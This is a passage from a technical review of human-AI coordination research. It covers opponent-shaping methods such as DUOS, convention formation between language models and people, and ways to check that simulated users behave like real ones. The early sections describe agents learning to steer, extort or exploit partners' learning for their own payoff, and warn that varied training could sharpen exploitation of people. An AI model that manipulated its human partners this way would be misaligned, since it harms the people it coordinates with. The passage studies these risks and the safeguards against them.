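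Two ordinary learners averaged 2.00 each in Chicken, because either could end up as the one who swerved. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper averaged 2.98 and the learner 1.01. In a stag hunt, where both players prefer the same equilibrium, the shaper raised both players' average rewards from 1.30 to 3.96.

Shaping may be especially easy with a CHAI partner, because anyone who knows its settings can calculate how each action will change its beliefs. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) proposes a method for agents whose partners update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The agent calculates how its actions will affect those beliefs several steps later, and adjusts its policy to produce the beliefs that should earn it the most reward. Mathematically, this resembles LOLA with beliefs in place of network weights. The researchers tested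 the method in games where players have hidden roles. In a reference game, a similar agent might teach its partner labels that let the speaker use fewer words but make the listener work harder.

### When both sides try to shape each other

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DUOS, the newest learning-aware method. A trained network determines how the agent's policy changes after each match. In matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma, the network uses only the payoffs and the agent's own experience, without access to the other player's policy or weights.

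In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS exploited ordinary learners. By the end of 50 matches, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When DUOS used its final policy from the first match onward, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the exploitation depended on how DUOS changed its behavior over time. But when two copies of DUOS played each other, they cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds.

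An experiment by Weis and colleagues suggests why two exploiters can end up cooperating. They trained an agent to adapt to its partner within a game, then froze its weights. A new agent trained against it learned to extort it, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents that had learned extortion then trained together, each pushed the other to cooperate more until both cooperated.

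In Chicken, this kind of pressure can backfire. When DUOS played M-FOS and another shaping method, SHAPER, neither side would swerve, so they mostly crashed. This is likely because a driver can only pressure the other by going straight, which is disastrous if both do it. The lever game above has the same problem. However, two copies of DUOS did well together in Chicken, while M-FOS and SHAPER did poorly against their own copies.

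Lee and colleagues suggest this is because M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only with ordinary learners, whereas DUOS spent 40% of its initial training with copies of itself. Similarly, an agent trained only with simulated people who eventually give way might be badly prepared for a person who holds out.

### Does the agent exploit people or just the simulator?

An agent that exploits a simulated partner may be exploiting how people learn or only a flaw in the simulator. To help tell which, Dezfouli and colleagues tested adversaries on learners the adversaries hadn't trained with. The table shows how often each learner chose the target square, where 50% would mean no bias. Q-learning is a reinforcement rule that keeps a running estimate of each action's value.

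| Adversary trained on a model of | Tested on | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| People | The same model | 76.4% |
| People | Real people | 70% |
| People | A model of Q-learning or a Q-learner | 55.2% |
| Q-learning | A Q-learner | 73.4% |
| Q-learning | The model of people | 58.1% |

About three quarters of the bias above 50% seen with the model of people carried over to real people. Much less carried over between people and Q-learning, in either direction. An agent that exploits a simple reinforcement rule may therefore have learned little that works on people.

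Go provides a more extreme example. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. These programs learned to exploit KataGo's weaknesses without learning to play Go well, and one of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the strongest of them.

A developer can use two tests to find out what an agent is exploiting. The first is to stop the simulated partner from learning. If the agent keeps its whole advantage, it isn't exploiting learning. The second is to pair the agent with partners that learn in other ways. If the advantage disappears, the agent was probably relying on a quirk of the original simulator. If the advantage remains, only tests with real people can show whether it carries over to them.

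### Safeguards

Training an agent with partners that follow different learning rules makes it harder for the agent to rely on the quirks of one simulator. But a method of exploitation that works on reinforcement learners, fictitious-play partners and CHAI partners is more likely to work on people too. Training with varied partners could therefore make the agent better at exploiting people unless its objective also changes.

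Training against exploiters protects the agent rather than its partner. It made DUOS less than half as exploitable in matching pennies, a purely competitive game. The adversaries in such training can also learn to be useless partners, so *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) restricts the adversary to valid cooperative policies drawn from a model trained on cooperative play.

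Developers can also limit an agent's influence directly, such as by capping how many rounds it may hold out. Chasnov and colleagues say that limits may be necessary when a machine's goals conflict with people's. A cap would also stop some attempts to lead people to conventions that are better for them. If people learn what the cap is, they can outlast the agent, as in the lever example with five misses. The person then earns 30, less than the 40 they would have earned if the agent had complied from the start.

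Another option is to include the person's own payoff in the agent's reward. In the lever game, an agent that maximizes the combined payoff would comply, because that earns 60 instead of 54. In the soup example, it would fetch the onions if the developer counted the person's effort. But this can leave the agent open to exploitation. When Garcia Segura and colleagues rewarded a shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium shifted to one where the shaper cooperated and the learner betrayed it.

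*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) describes a learner that mainly tries to raise the total payoff when the two sides' payoffs are close, and to reduce the difference when they aren't. In simulations of a game with the same structure as Chicken, two selfish learners often ended up with one always giving way. If one learner used this rule and the other stayed selfish, the pair usually reached a fair and efficient outcome, either both cooperating or taking turns, depending on the payoffs. In the lever game, taking turns would earn each side 30.

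McAvoy and colleagues also analyzed data from people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and found that selfish learning couldn't fully explain their behavior when fairness conflicted with earning more. A simulated person who cares only about their own payoff may therefore accept unfair conventions that a real person would resist.

The fairer rule works only if it can compare the two sides' true payoffs. In the soup example, if the rule used only the team's score, the two payoffs would look equal. The robot would then act to raise the team's score, and it would still wait for the person to fetch the onions.

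## Do conventions practised with language models carry over to people?

The simulated people in the lever and soup examples only choose between a few actions. An agent that has to describe things needs a partner who understands ordinary language, but CHAI partners can handle only a few words. A developer could instead use a language model as the simulated person, since it can handle almost any wording. Results with real people are mixed. A speaker that practised with a model listener later formed conventions with human listeners, but copies of GPT-5 that coordinated almost perfectly with each other did much worse with people.

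### Early attempts

One early approach used a neural network's weights in place of CHAI's lexicon and adjusted them during the game. In *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019) built a listener from a network that writes captions for photographs. After each trial, they adjusted the weights so that the speaker's description fit the target better than it fit the other pictures. If the description was "two men are sitting on a bench", they also trained the network on "two men" and "a bench" so that it would link shorter labels to the target. Training also penalised changes to the network's captions for unrelated pictures. Accuracy on other sets of pictures fell by 2% with this penalty and by 10% without it.

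The researchers had 57 people describe photographs to this listener, which chose among four very similar pictures. It was right 37% of the time in the first round and 93% in the sixth, compared with 25% for guessing. People could have caused this improvement by finding descriptions that the original network understood. To check this, the researchers gave the same messages to a copy that never learned, and its accuracy stayed only slightly above chance. People did adapt too, since they seemed to shorten their descriptions only once the listener began to get them right. But they wrote these messages to a listener that was learning, so the check can't show how they would have treated one that never improved.

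Large language models made a simpler approach possible, in which the program keeps the whole game in the model's input without changing its weights. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested five models that could read text and images. Each game had four similar photographs, and each photograph was the target six times. When given only the rules of the game, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus wrote longer descriptions as the game went on, and the other two models mostly repeated themselves.

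Instructions helped only if they were very specific. When the researchers told the models to give no more information than necessary, GPT-4 and Claude shortened their descriptions but kept changing the words. An explicit instruction to shorten descriptions led to the same problem. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude came close to the human pattern only when they were also told to reuse earlier words and to keep the final label for the rest of the game.

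### The word novelty rate

To measure these changes in wording, Hua and Artzi introduced the word novelty rate. It compares a description with the previous description of the same picture. Vaduguru and colleagues calculate it as

(words inserted + words replaced) / (words in the previous description)

Deleted words cost nothing, because people drop words as they form a convention. Articles and similar words don't count.

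Suppose a speaker first says "black cat, fluffy tail". If the next description is "black cat", the rate is 0. If it is "sleepy cat", there is one new word, which is divided by the four words in the first description to give a rate of 0.25. "Dark kitten" would score 0.5 even though it means much the same as "black cat", and a listener might wonder whether the speaker now means a different picture. A low rate isn't enough to show that a convention has formed. The descriptions also have to get shorter, because a speaker who repeats a long description word for word scores 0 too.

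### Models as listeners

The models did better as listeners. In these tests, the simulated speaker was stationary, because it replayed messages from recorded games between people.

GPT-4's accuracy rose slightly over the game, from 89% to 91%, when the program reshuffled the pictures for every trial. It fell from 88% to 84% when GPT-4 had no record of earlier trials, so the short labels were harder to understand without that history. GPT-4 and Claude reached 100% when each picture kept the same letter throughout the game, but a model can then succeed without using the pictures, by finding a similar earlier description and repeating its letter.

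### Training a speaker with a model listener

Vaduguru and colleagues used a model's ability to listen to train another model to speak. Their frozen listener, which reads the record of the current game, takes part in training as follows:

1. *Set up a game.* Choose four pictures. Each is the target five times, for a total of 20 rounds.
2. *Sample descriptions.* In each round, the speaker model writes four possible descriptions of the target, using the record of earlier rounds.
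3. *Get the listener's guesses.* The listener makes a separate guess for each description.
4. *Choose the best description.* This is the shortest one that led to a correct guess. Pair it with every longer description and every description that failed.
5. *Continue the game.* Pick one of the four descriptions at random, add it and the listener's guess to the record, and start the next round.
6. *Train the speaker.* After 400 or 500 games, adjust the speaker's weights to favor the better description in each pair.

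For example, suppose the four descriptions have 12, 9, 7 and 5 words, and the listener misunderstands only the shortest. The 7-word description is then preferred to the other three. If the listener understands the 5-word description a few rounds later, that one becomes the best.

The speaker can learn to start with long descriptions and finish with short ones because short ones are more likely to succeed once the listener has a record to interpret them with. The procedure doesn't directly reward the speaker for using fewer words than in the last round. If the listener ignored the record, a brief label would be no more likely to work in round 20 than in round 1, so the speaker would have no reason to shorten its descriptions during the game. The researchers didn't test such a listener, but comparing it with the adaptive one would show directly how much an adaptive partner contributes.

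To keep the listener from just matching descriptions to letters, the program showed it the pictures a second time, in a new order, before each guess.

### Results with human listeners

The researchers then tested the speaker with people who had to pick the right picture. Each person played one game with the trained speaker and one with a comparison speaker.

| Change over the game with the trained speaker | Photographs | Tangrams |
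|---|---|---|
| Message length | 41% shorter | 29% shorter |
| Success | 16% higher | 27% higher |
| Response time, by the fourth repetition | 52% faster | 35% faster |

People would probably have become faster anyway as they got used to the pictures. But on the last repetition, they also answered the trained speaker faster than they answered the comparison speakers. Part of this advantage could be because short messages take less time to read. People who played with photographs had no clear preference between the speakers, so they may not have noticed the difference much.

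Training had to account for both success and message length. A speaker trained only for success wrote messages that grew 7% longer over the game, although listeners understood it more often. A speaker trained only for brevity did so badly with photographs that the accuracy of its listener, GPT-5-mini, fell almost to chance. No people played with this speaker. The results also depend on the starting model. The main speakers were versions of Google's Gemma 3. A speaker based on another model, Pixtral, shortened its messages by only 13% in a test with GPT-5-mini.

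In this setting, conventions practised with a model do carry over to people. It probably helped that people had only four pictures to choose from and that they only listened, so the model never had to understand a label that a person had made up.

Second, the models started from human descriptions. The researchers used no recordings of people playing repeated games, but they gave the photograph speaker sample captions written by people, and they trained both listeners and the visual part of the tangram speaker on human descriptions. The speakers therefore learned to shorten the kind of descriptions people already understood.

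### Learning from television scripts

In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) trained models on examples of human conventions instead. They searched 2,000 television scripts for places where a character mentions something again in fewer words. Training favors the short phrase at a repeated mention, but favors the original long phrase at a first mention so that the model doesn't start with a label nobody else could know. The scripts yielded about 21,000 such pairs of phrases.

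The models played a text-only game in which a speaker describes everyday items, such as a dustpan, without naming them. Over six repetitions, a trained version of Gemma cut its messages by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and a trained version of Llama cut them by 14%. Without this training, models often wrote longer messages as the game went on. Human speakers got down to 17 characters. The listener was GPT-4o-mini, so it isn't known whether people would find the shortened descriptions as easy to follow.

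Television scripts can teach a model how people shorten their descriptions, but not when a listener will understand the shorter version. The examples don't depend on whether a listener understood, so training on them does little to teach the model to return to a longer description after a mistake. Hua and colleagues leave that ability to future work. Vaduguru and colleagues' method uses the listener's responses, but it works only if the simulated listener misunderstands roughly the same things that people do.

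Both studies also found that many human speakers don't settle on conventions. Of the 200 people who described items in the text-only game, 35.5% kept changing their wording. Hua and colleagues think some had misread the instructions as requiring a new description each time, and left this group out of the comparison with the models. Vaduguru and colleagues found the same pattern in 9 of 30 speakers with photographs and 6 of 12 with tangrams. Listeners paired with these speakers took longer to respond. A simulator fitted only to the consistent speakers would leave out a kind of partner an agent is likely to meet.

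### GPT-5 with people

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), two partners played 50 rounds with ten tangrams, so each figure was the target five times. The partners took turns describing and choosing, which tested communication in both directions, and they saw the right answer after each round. The researchers used GPT-5 without extra training and didn't tell people whether their partner was a person or a model.

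| Pair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Words at the start | Words at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | Between the other two | About 30 |

The two copies of GPT-5 ended up more accurate than two people, but they hardly shortened their messages. About 68% of descriptions in human pairs were analogies, such as "the ice skater", compared with 5% in GPT-5 pairs, which mostly described the figures' shapes and angles or mixed the two approaches.

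Mixed pairs improved slowly. People wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, and when they proposed a short name, GPT-5 often didn't adopt it. Speakers generally reused more of a figure's previous description if it had worked, but this effect wasn't significant when GPT-5 was describing a figure to a person.

The researchers then wrote a "humanlike" prompt for GPT-5, with instructions to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further over the game. They refined this prompt in games between two copies of GPT-5 until the messages looked human and shortened at about the human rate. The pairs were concise and very accurate in those games.

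With people, the same prompt made mixed pairs write about as briefly as human pairs, and GPT-5 reused more of a description after that description had succeeded. Misunderstandings persisted, however. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the original prompt (p = 0.04) but still far below that of human pairs. Because the researchers developed the prompt with a model partner, this is the most direct evidence that success with such a partner may not carry over to people.

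Prompting the model to sound human didn't solve the problem either. With that prompt, 59% of people thought their partner was human, which isn't significantly different from guessing. With the original prompt, 12% did.

### Why do two copies of GPT-5 do so well?

Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need a shared way of seeing the figures before they can build conventions, and that two copies of a model have one. Another possibility is that the copies match new descriptions to earlier ones, as Hua and Artzi's listeners could. By the end, GPT-5 pairs repeated about twice as much of their earlier wording as human pairs did. A listener could use the repeated wording to find the right figure even if it interpreted the picture poorly, but this would work less well with a person who keeps rewording the description. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

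Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shared wording comes from playing together in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*. They compared real GPT-5 pairs with artificial pairs, made by combining descriptions of the same tangram from two different games. About 98% of turns contained shared wording in both. For people, shared wording almost disappeared in the artificial pairs.

GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's, so nearly all of them would contain some shared words anyway. The measure was so close to its maximum that it could hardly have detected a benefit from playing together. The GPT-5 pairs in the other experiment must also have learned something during the game, since they started at 56%. Perhaps they used wording that any copy of GPT-5 would have chosen, and learned only which figure that wording referred to.

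### Why did other model pairs get worse?

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, found that pairs of models failed to form conventions even with each other. One partner described 12 baskets, and the other had to put pictures of them in the right order. Over four rounds, human pairs improved from 80% to more than 90%, while pairs of GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77%. The models used about three times as many words as people in the first round and didn't use fewer in later rounds.

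In mixed pairs, when GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points per round. When a person described them to GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other kind of pair and didn't improve, even though these pairs put the most effort into talking.

The task differed from the tangram game in several ways that could matter:

| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
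|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 10 tangrams | 12 baskets |
| Roles | Swapped every round | Fixed |
| Conversation | One description, then a choice | Free chat |
| Pictures from earlier rounds | Stayed in the model's input | Removed from the input |
| Model | GPT-5, low reasoning | GPT-5.2, no reasoning |

Part of the decline had little to do with conventions, because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds. In small follow-up tests that let the models reason before answering, pairs scored between 92% and 100% in the fourth round. Each test had at most two runs, but the results suggest that some of the decline came from the "no reasoning" setting.

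Members of both research teams then worked together to find out why their results differed. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of GPT-5.5 play five rounds with baskets. The researchers prompted the models either to be informative but concise or to shorten their descriptions, down to one or two words in later rounds.

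With the first prompt, GPT-5.2 pairs used an average of 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs used 710. The second prompt cut these averages by 63% and 76%, respectively. By the fifth round, GPT-5.5 used fewer than three words to describe each basket, and its pairs were 97.5% accurate. The accuracy of GPT-5.2 pairs dropped to 92.5% because some of their short labels, such as "dark round basket", could fit more than one basket.

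The researchers conclude that the prompts explain the disagreement between the earlier studies. This is plausible for message length, but not for accuracy, which was high with both prompts. Accuracy more likely differed because the new experiment, like the tangram study, kept the pictures from earlier rounds in the input, so the models could check which basket an old description referred to. The researchers didn't test this separately.

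### Using a language model as the simulated person

An agent's score with a copy of the same model can poorly predict how it will do with people. GPT-5 reached 99% with its copy but only about 70% with a person. There is a similar risk when agents trained together develop private signals, but copies of a model already share habits before their first game.

Testing an agent with a different model is an easy first check. In the basket study, GPT-5.2 paired with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 reached between 8% and 63% accuracy in the last round, compared with 77% for two copies of GPT-5.2. Each combination again played only one or two games, and results from two different models may not hold for a model and a person. But an agent that fails with another model may be relying on habits that only its own copies share.

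Off-the-shelf models make better simulated listeners than speakers. An agent that practices listening to an ordinarily prompted GPT-5 will hear long descriptions of shapes and get little practice with the short names that people invent. A developer can tell the model to be brief, but it may then shorten its descriptions on a fixed schedule, like the stationary speaker that drops five words every round.

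Training a model to act as a person may work better. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulated user trained partly on human conversations. When tested with nine other simulated users across eight environments, agents that trained with it did better than agents that trained with GPT-5.5. The training therefore carries over to other simulators, but all nine were models, so this result doesn't show whether it carries over to people.

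The evidence on newer models is also incomplete, because the basket games with GPT-5.5 involved no people and nobody seems to have repeated the mixed-pair experiments with a model more recent than GPT-5.2. Newer models may interpret tangrams and baskets better, which could help mixed pairs even if they still don't shorten their descriptions unless told to.

A useful next experiment would be to have people describe tangrams to the listener that Vaduguru and colleagues trained. The listener learned from human descriptions, so if a shared starting point is what matters, it should interpret people's invented names more accurately than GPT-5 does.

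## How can one check that a simulator adapts as people do?

With the "humanlike" prompt, pairs of GPT-5 instances shortened their messages about as quickly as people do, but the model still often failed to understand real people or be understood by them. A shortening curve is an average, and simulators that respond very differently to their partners can have almost the same curve.

Suppose two simulated speakers start with 32-word descriptions. The first halves its description every round, whatever the listener does. The second halves it after a correct pick and repeats it unchanged after an error. By the fourth round, the first speaker is down to 4 words with any listener. The second averages 4.6 words with a listener who is wrong once in 20 trials, and 13.5 with an agent that is wrong half the time. A developer who compared these speakers with recordings of successful human pairs would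 see little difference between them. But a confused agent would get an unexplained label from the first speaker and a useful description from the second.

### Six measurements

| Check | What to compute | Result for people | Fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortening curve | Average ln(words) at each repetition | 41 words to 8 over six rounds, with the steepest drop first | Dropping the same number of words every round |
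| Response to feedback | ln(nₜ/nₜ₋₁) for the same figure, after a correct pick and after an error | The ratio nₜ/nₜ₋₁ is about 24% lower after a correct pick | Shortening on a schedule |
| Return to longer descriptions | Change in length when the partner changes | About 54% more words | One memory for all partners |
| Transfer | Change in the first description from one partner to the next | About 18% fewer words per partner | A blank memory for each partner |
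| Spread of conventions | Similarity of labels within pairs and between pairs | Much higher within pairs | Everyone settling on the same label |
| Spread of adaptability | Each person's rate of switching after a disagreement | Some people switch and others never do | One adaptability for everybody |

Here nₜ is the number of words the speaker uses for a figure at repetition t. The feedback measure has to compare descriptions of the same figure. In the 83 pairs that Hawkins and colleagues studied, speakers used slightly fewer words on the trial right after an error, because errors tended to follow long descriptions of difficult figures and the next figure was usually easier. A developer who compared consecutive trials could wrongly conclude that errors make people briefer.

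The same data provide two more tests. Only 57% of the words in last-round descriptions had appeared in the first description of that figure, so a simulator that only deletes words can't produce the other 43%. The share of listeners who sent at least one message, such as a question, also fell from 75% in the first round to 4% in the last.

One can measure how much conventions differ between pairs by comparing the similarity of description vectors within pairs with their similarity between pairs. In the human data, the difference between the two averages was 2.65 times the typical spread of the similarities. But vectors that average many words tend to be similar, so labels may seem to diverge only because they get shorter. Hawkins and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with words shuffled between figures, to see how much of the similarity could come from length alone.

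Estimates based on a few disagreements per person can easily exaggerate how much people differ in adaptability. If everybody had an adaptability of 0.5 and faced four disagreements, on average one person in 16 would never switch and one in 16 would switch every time, so their estimates would range from 0 to 1 even though they were equally adaptable. A developer should therefore give the simulated people as many disagreements as the real people had, and compare the two sets of estimates.

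### Reversion and generalization

The checks on partner changes come from the CHAI simulations, where a description has either one word or two. Hawkins and colleagues calculated two statistics from the probability that the speaker uses two words:

reversion = P(first trial with the new partner) − P(last trial with the old partner)

generalization = P(first trial with the last partner) − P(first trial with the first partner)

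The table applies them to three simulated speakers with invented probabilities.

| Speaker's memory | Partner 1, first trial | Partner 1, last trial | Partner 2, first trial | Partner 3, first trial | Reversion | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial pooling | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| Complete pooling | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.75 |
| No pooling | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 |

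People show positive reversion and negative generalization. A speaker with one memory for all partners generalizes most strongly, so a developer who looked only at generalization would choose the wrong design.

Hawkins and colleagues simulated ten networks at each parameter setting and used t-tests to check that the changes were larger than expected by chance. This establishes the direction of each effect, but its size must also match what people do. For ordinary language, one can replace the probabilities with the logarithm of the number of words. For listeners who had missed the first game, the averages from Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment give a reversion of ln(30.4/8.2) = 1.31 and a generalization of ln(30.4/40.7) = −0.29. In the later online experiment with groups of four, reversion was only 0.43.

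The two experiments differed in many ways. One used speech and twelve figures, while the other used typing and four. The online listeners had also learned from other partners, and the same person didn't always speak before and after a change of partner. A developer should therefore run the simulator in a copy of the experiment that produced the human results.

Simulators also allow a more controlled test than people do, because the developer can copy a simulated speaker at the end of a game. One copy then gets a new partner while the other continues with the old one. Both copies have had the same practice, so any systematic difference between them comes from the change of partner.

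### Teammates that modeled people more deeply

Tracing can make a model look accurate because the model gets the person's real choice before it predicts the next one. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a harder test of Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. From the first trial onward, the model's input contains its own choices and the feedback on them instead of the person's. *Centaur* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, reported that similar free-running simulations in three experiments matched both the average person's behavior and the distribution of behavior across people.

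*Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, 2025) studies instance-based teammates in a game where a medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms in a burning building. Sometimes they save more people by going to the same room, and sometimes by separating. The basic agent remembered which of its own choices had worked and ignored its partner. The deeper agent used a copy of the basic model to predict its partner's choice, then chose the room that best fit that prediction.

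In simulations, a basic agent paired with a deeper one did better than two agents of the same kind, especially when they had to separate. The researchers then paired people with these agents for 90 trials and analyzed data from 194 participants. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible payoff) to 1 (the best), teams averaged 0.64 with the deeper agent, 0.65 with the basic one, and 0.54 with an agent that chose at random.

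The deeper agent's model of people was probably too inaccurate. With default settings, the basic model matched at most 65% of people's choices, even by the end of the game. When the researchers fitted the settings to each person, it matched 80% by the fifth of 30 blocks. In later simulations where the players had to separate, a deeper agent with these fitted models did better than one with the default model, and its advantage grew over the game.

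These later simulations are much weaker evidence than a new experiment would be. The "human" in them was a recording of choices that stayed the same whatever the agent did, and the researchers had fitted the model to those choices. Fitting the model to the first half of each person's game and predicting the second half would be a fairer test. In the original experiment, the researchers also hid the agent's choices from participants, who could respond only to its effect on their payoffs.

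### Realistic hands, but no view of the teammate

Simmons and colleagues compared their cognitively constrained partners with people in October 2026, but only when each played alone. In their version of Lunar Lander, an agent controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters. The simulated partners take about 140 to 190 milliseconds to react and can't notice small changes in speed or tilt.

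Twenty people each flew ten landings with both controls, and the simulated players flew the same landings. The researchers summarized each player with 22 features and compared the groups by their energy distance:

2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

Here X and X′ are two players drawn at random from one group, Y and Y′ are two from the other, and E is an average over such draws. Subtracting the differences within each group prevents a varied group from seeming distant just because it is varied. Constrained players were closer to the people than unconstrained players were, at a distance of 4.12 compared with 7.41. They were still easy to tell from people, since two random halves of the human group were only about 1.19 apart.

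The constrained players also varied too little in some respects. People held the main engine on for an average of 562 milliseconds per press, with a standard deviation of 171 between players. The constrained players averaged 353 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of only 49.

The larger omission is that the simulated partner is unaware of its teammate's actions. It senses how the craft moves but gets no signal when the agent fires the main engine, whereas a person would see the exhaust. Simmons and colleagues left this out deliberately, because an agent might come to depend on a partner that noticed all its actions. They suggest that a more faithful partner would notice some of them. The partners also learned to fly alone, so their training didn't reward them for learning a teammate's habits.

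The researchers say that people adapt over time and that their work concerns first encounters. The solo comparison supports the simulated partners' reaction times and perception, but doesn't test whether the partners form conventions. A planned study will have 100 people fly 20 landings with each of four types of agent. Comparing the early and late landings would provide some evidence about adaptation.

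### Changing the agent on purpose

Recordings of people with one kind of partner may not show how they would react to another. For example, recordings of people with a robot that always insisted could not have shown how people in the hallway experiment responded to a robot that had given way.

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, address this problem for simulated users of coding agents. They started with 89 recorded sessions and found the agent's actions that each user had objected to, such as saving a change too early. They then replayed each session with an agent told to repeat those actions and another told to avoid them. A realistic simulated user should have less to complain about with the second agent. The score for each replay was

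s · (n_real + 1)/(n_sim + 1)

where s is the share of the user's goals that the agent met, and n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. If the real user sent five messages and the agent met 80% of the goals, the score is 1.2 when the simulated user needs three messages and 0.53 when it needs eight.

| Simulated user | Similarity to the real user's next reply (0–100) | How often the more careful agent won |
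|---|---|---|
| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 66.3% |
| SWE-Together | 51.3 | 55.6% |
| SWE-Interact | 35.0 | 50.6% |
| Given only the user's goals | 26.3 | 55.1% |

SWE-WhatIf and SWE-Together reproduced recorded replies almost equally well, but only SWE-WhatIf distinguished between the agents significantly more often than chance. SWE-Together chooses from a script of the user's recorded messages. When the new agent did something different, no message fit, and the simulated user mostly accepted the work or told the agent to continue.

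This test checks the direction of a response but not its size, since nobody knows what the real user would have said. For conventions, researchers can measure how people respond by randomly assigning them to agents that behave differently. One agent might make planned errors, another might change a label after the pair has settled on it, and a third might keep to its own conventions whatever its partner does. A developer could then fit the simulator to the people who met one agent and use it to predict how people behaved with the other agents.

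### Simulated and real users over many turns

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real users on a much larger scale. In the study, 451 people and 31 language models played customers in the same 165 tasks, with the same service agent. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, the best model scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, which tended to give more information upfront and complain less.

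The index includes a measure of how customers react to errors, but that measure counts certain words and changes of approach across the whole conversation, so a simulated customer who complained at random could score well. To measure adaptation, one would have to compare what customers do just after an error with what they do at other times.

Similar averages can also hide other differences. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), simulated users wrote messages of about human length, but 23.8% of their messages described what they were about to do, compared with 1.3% for people, a figure based on only 154 messages. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that 24 simulated users covered the range of real behavior poorly in coding and writing tasks, and that combining simulators with complementary behavior was a first step toward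 closing the gap.

An imperfect simulator can still be useful for ranking agents. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in tests of AI assistants. In a later comparison of six simulators, the one from *SimulatorArena* agreed best with a reference ranking of agents, but another behaved most like real users.

That comparison comes from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which also tested whether existing measurements can detect faults in simulated users. The researchers planted ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. Three existing sets of measurements detected only five or six of them, and simulated users told to accept broken work got better combined scores than unmodified ones. The researchers' own measurements detected all ten, but the same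 team had chosen the faults.

### A protocol

A developer could combine these methods as follows:

1. *Set aside human data.* Hold back some people and at least one whole condition, such as games in which the partner changes. Fit the simulator to the rest.
2. *Let the simulator run freely.* Copy the human experiment, including the number of games, and calculate all six measurements. Compare the gap between simulated and real people with the gap between two random halves of the human group.
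3. *Plant faults.* Make versions of the simulator with the faults in the first table, such as shortening on a schedule. If the checks don't catch them, improve the checks before trusting the simulator.
4. *Vary the agent.* Test whether the simulator predicts how people respond to agents that make errors, change labels, give way or insist.
5. *Keep some learning rules out of training.* For example, train the agent with CHAI and bounded-memory partners, and test it with fictitious-play and instance-based ones. Then swap the two groups. Include an agent trained with stationary partners, and give every agent the same test partners. Simmons and colleagues' agent scored 203 with new partners of the kind it had trained with and 267 with other kinds, mostly because its own kind was harder to work with. When it and the two strongest alternatives met the same unfamiliar partners, they did about equally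 well.
6. *Finish with repeated rounds with people.* Write down the simulator's predictions, then randomly assign people to agents. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using people for a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones. Each person should stay with one agent long enough to form a convention. The agent should then try a better one, after a short history with some people and a long history with others. Finally, give each person a new partner. NestRL's user study, with ten episodes per agent, was too short for all of this. Calculate the six measurements again from these games.
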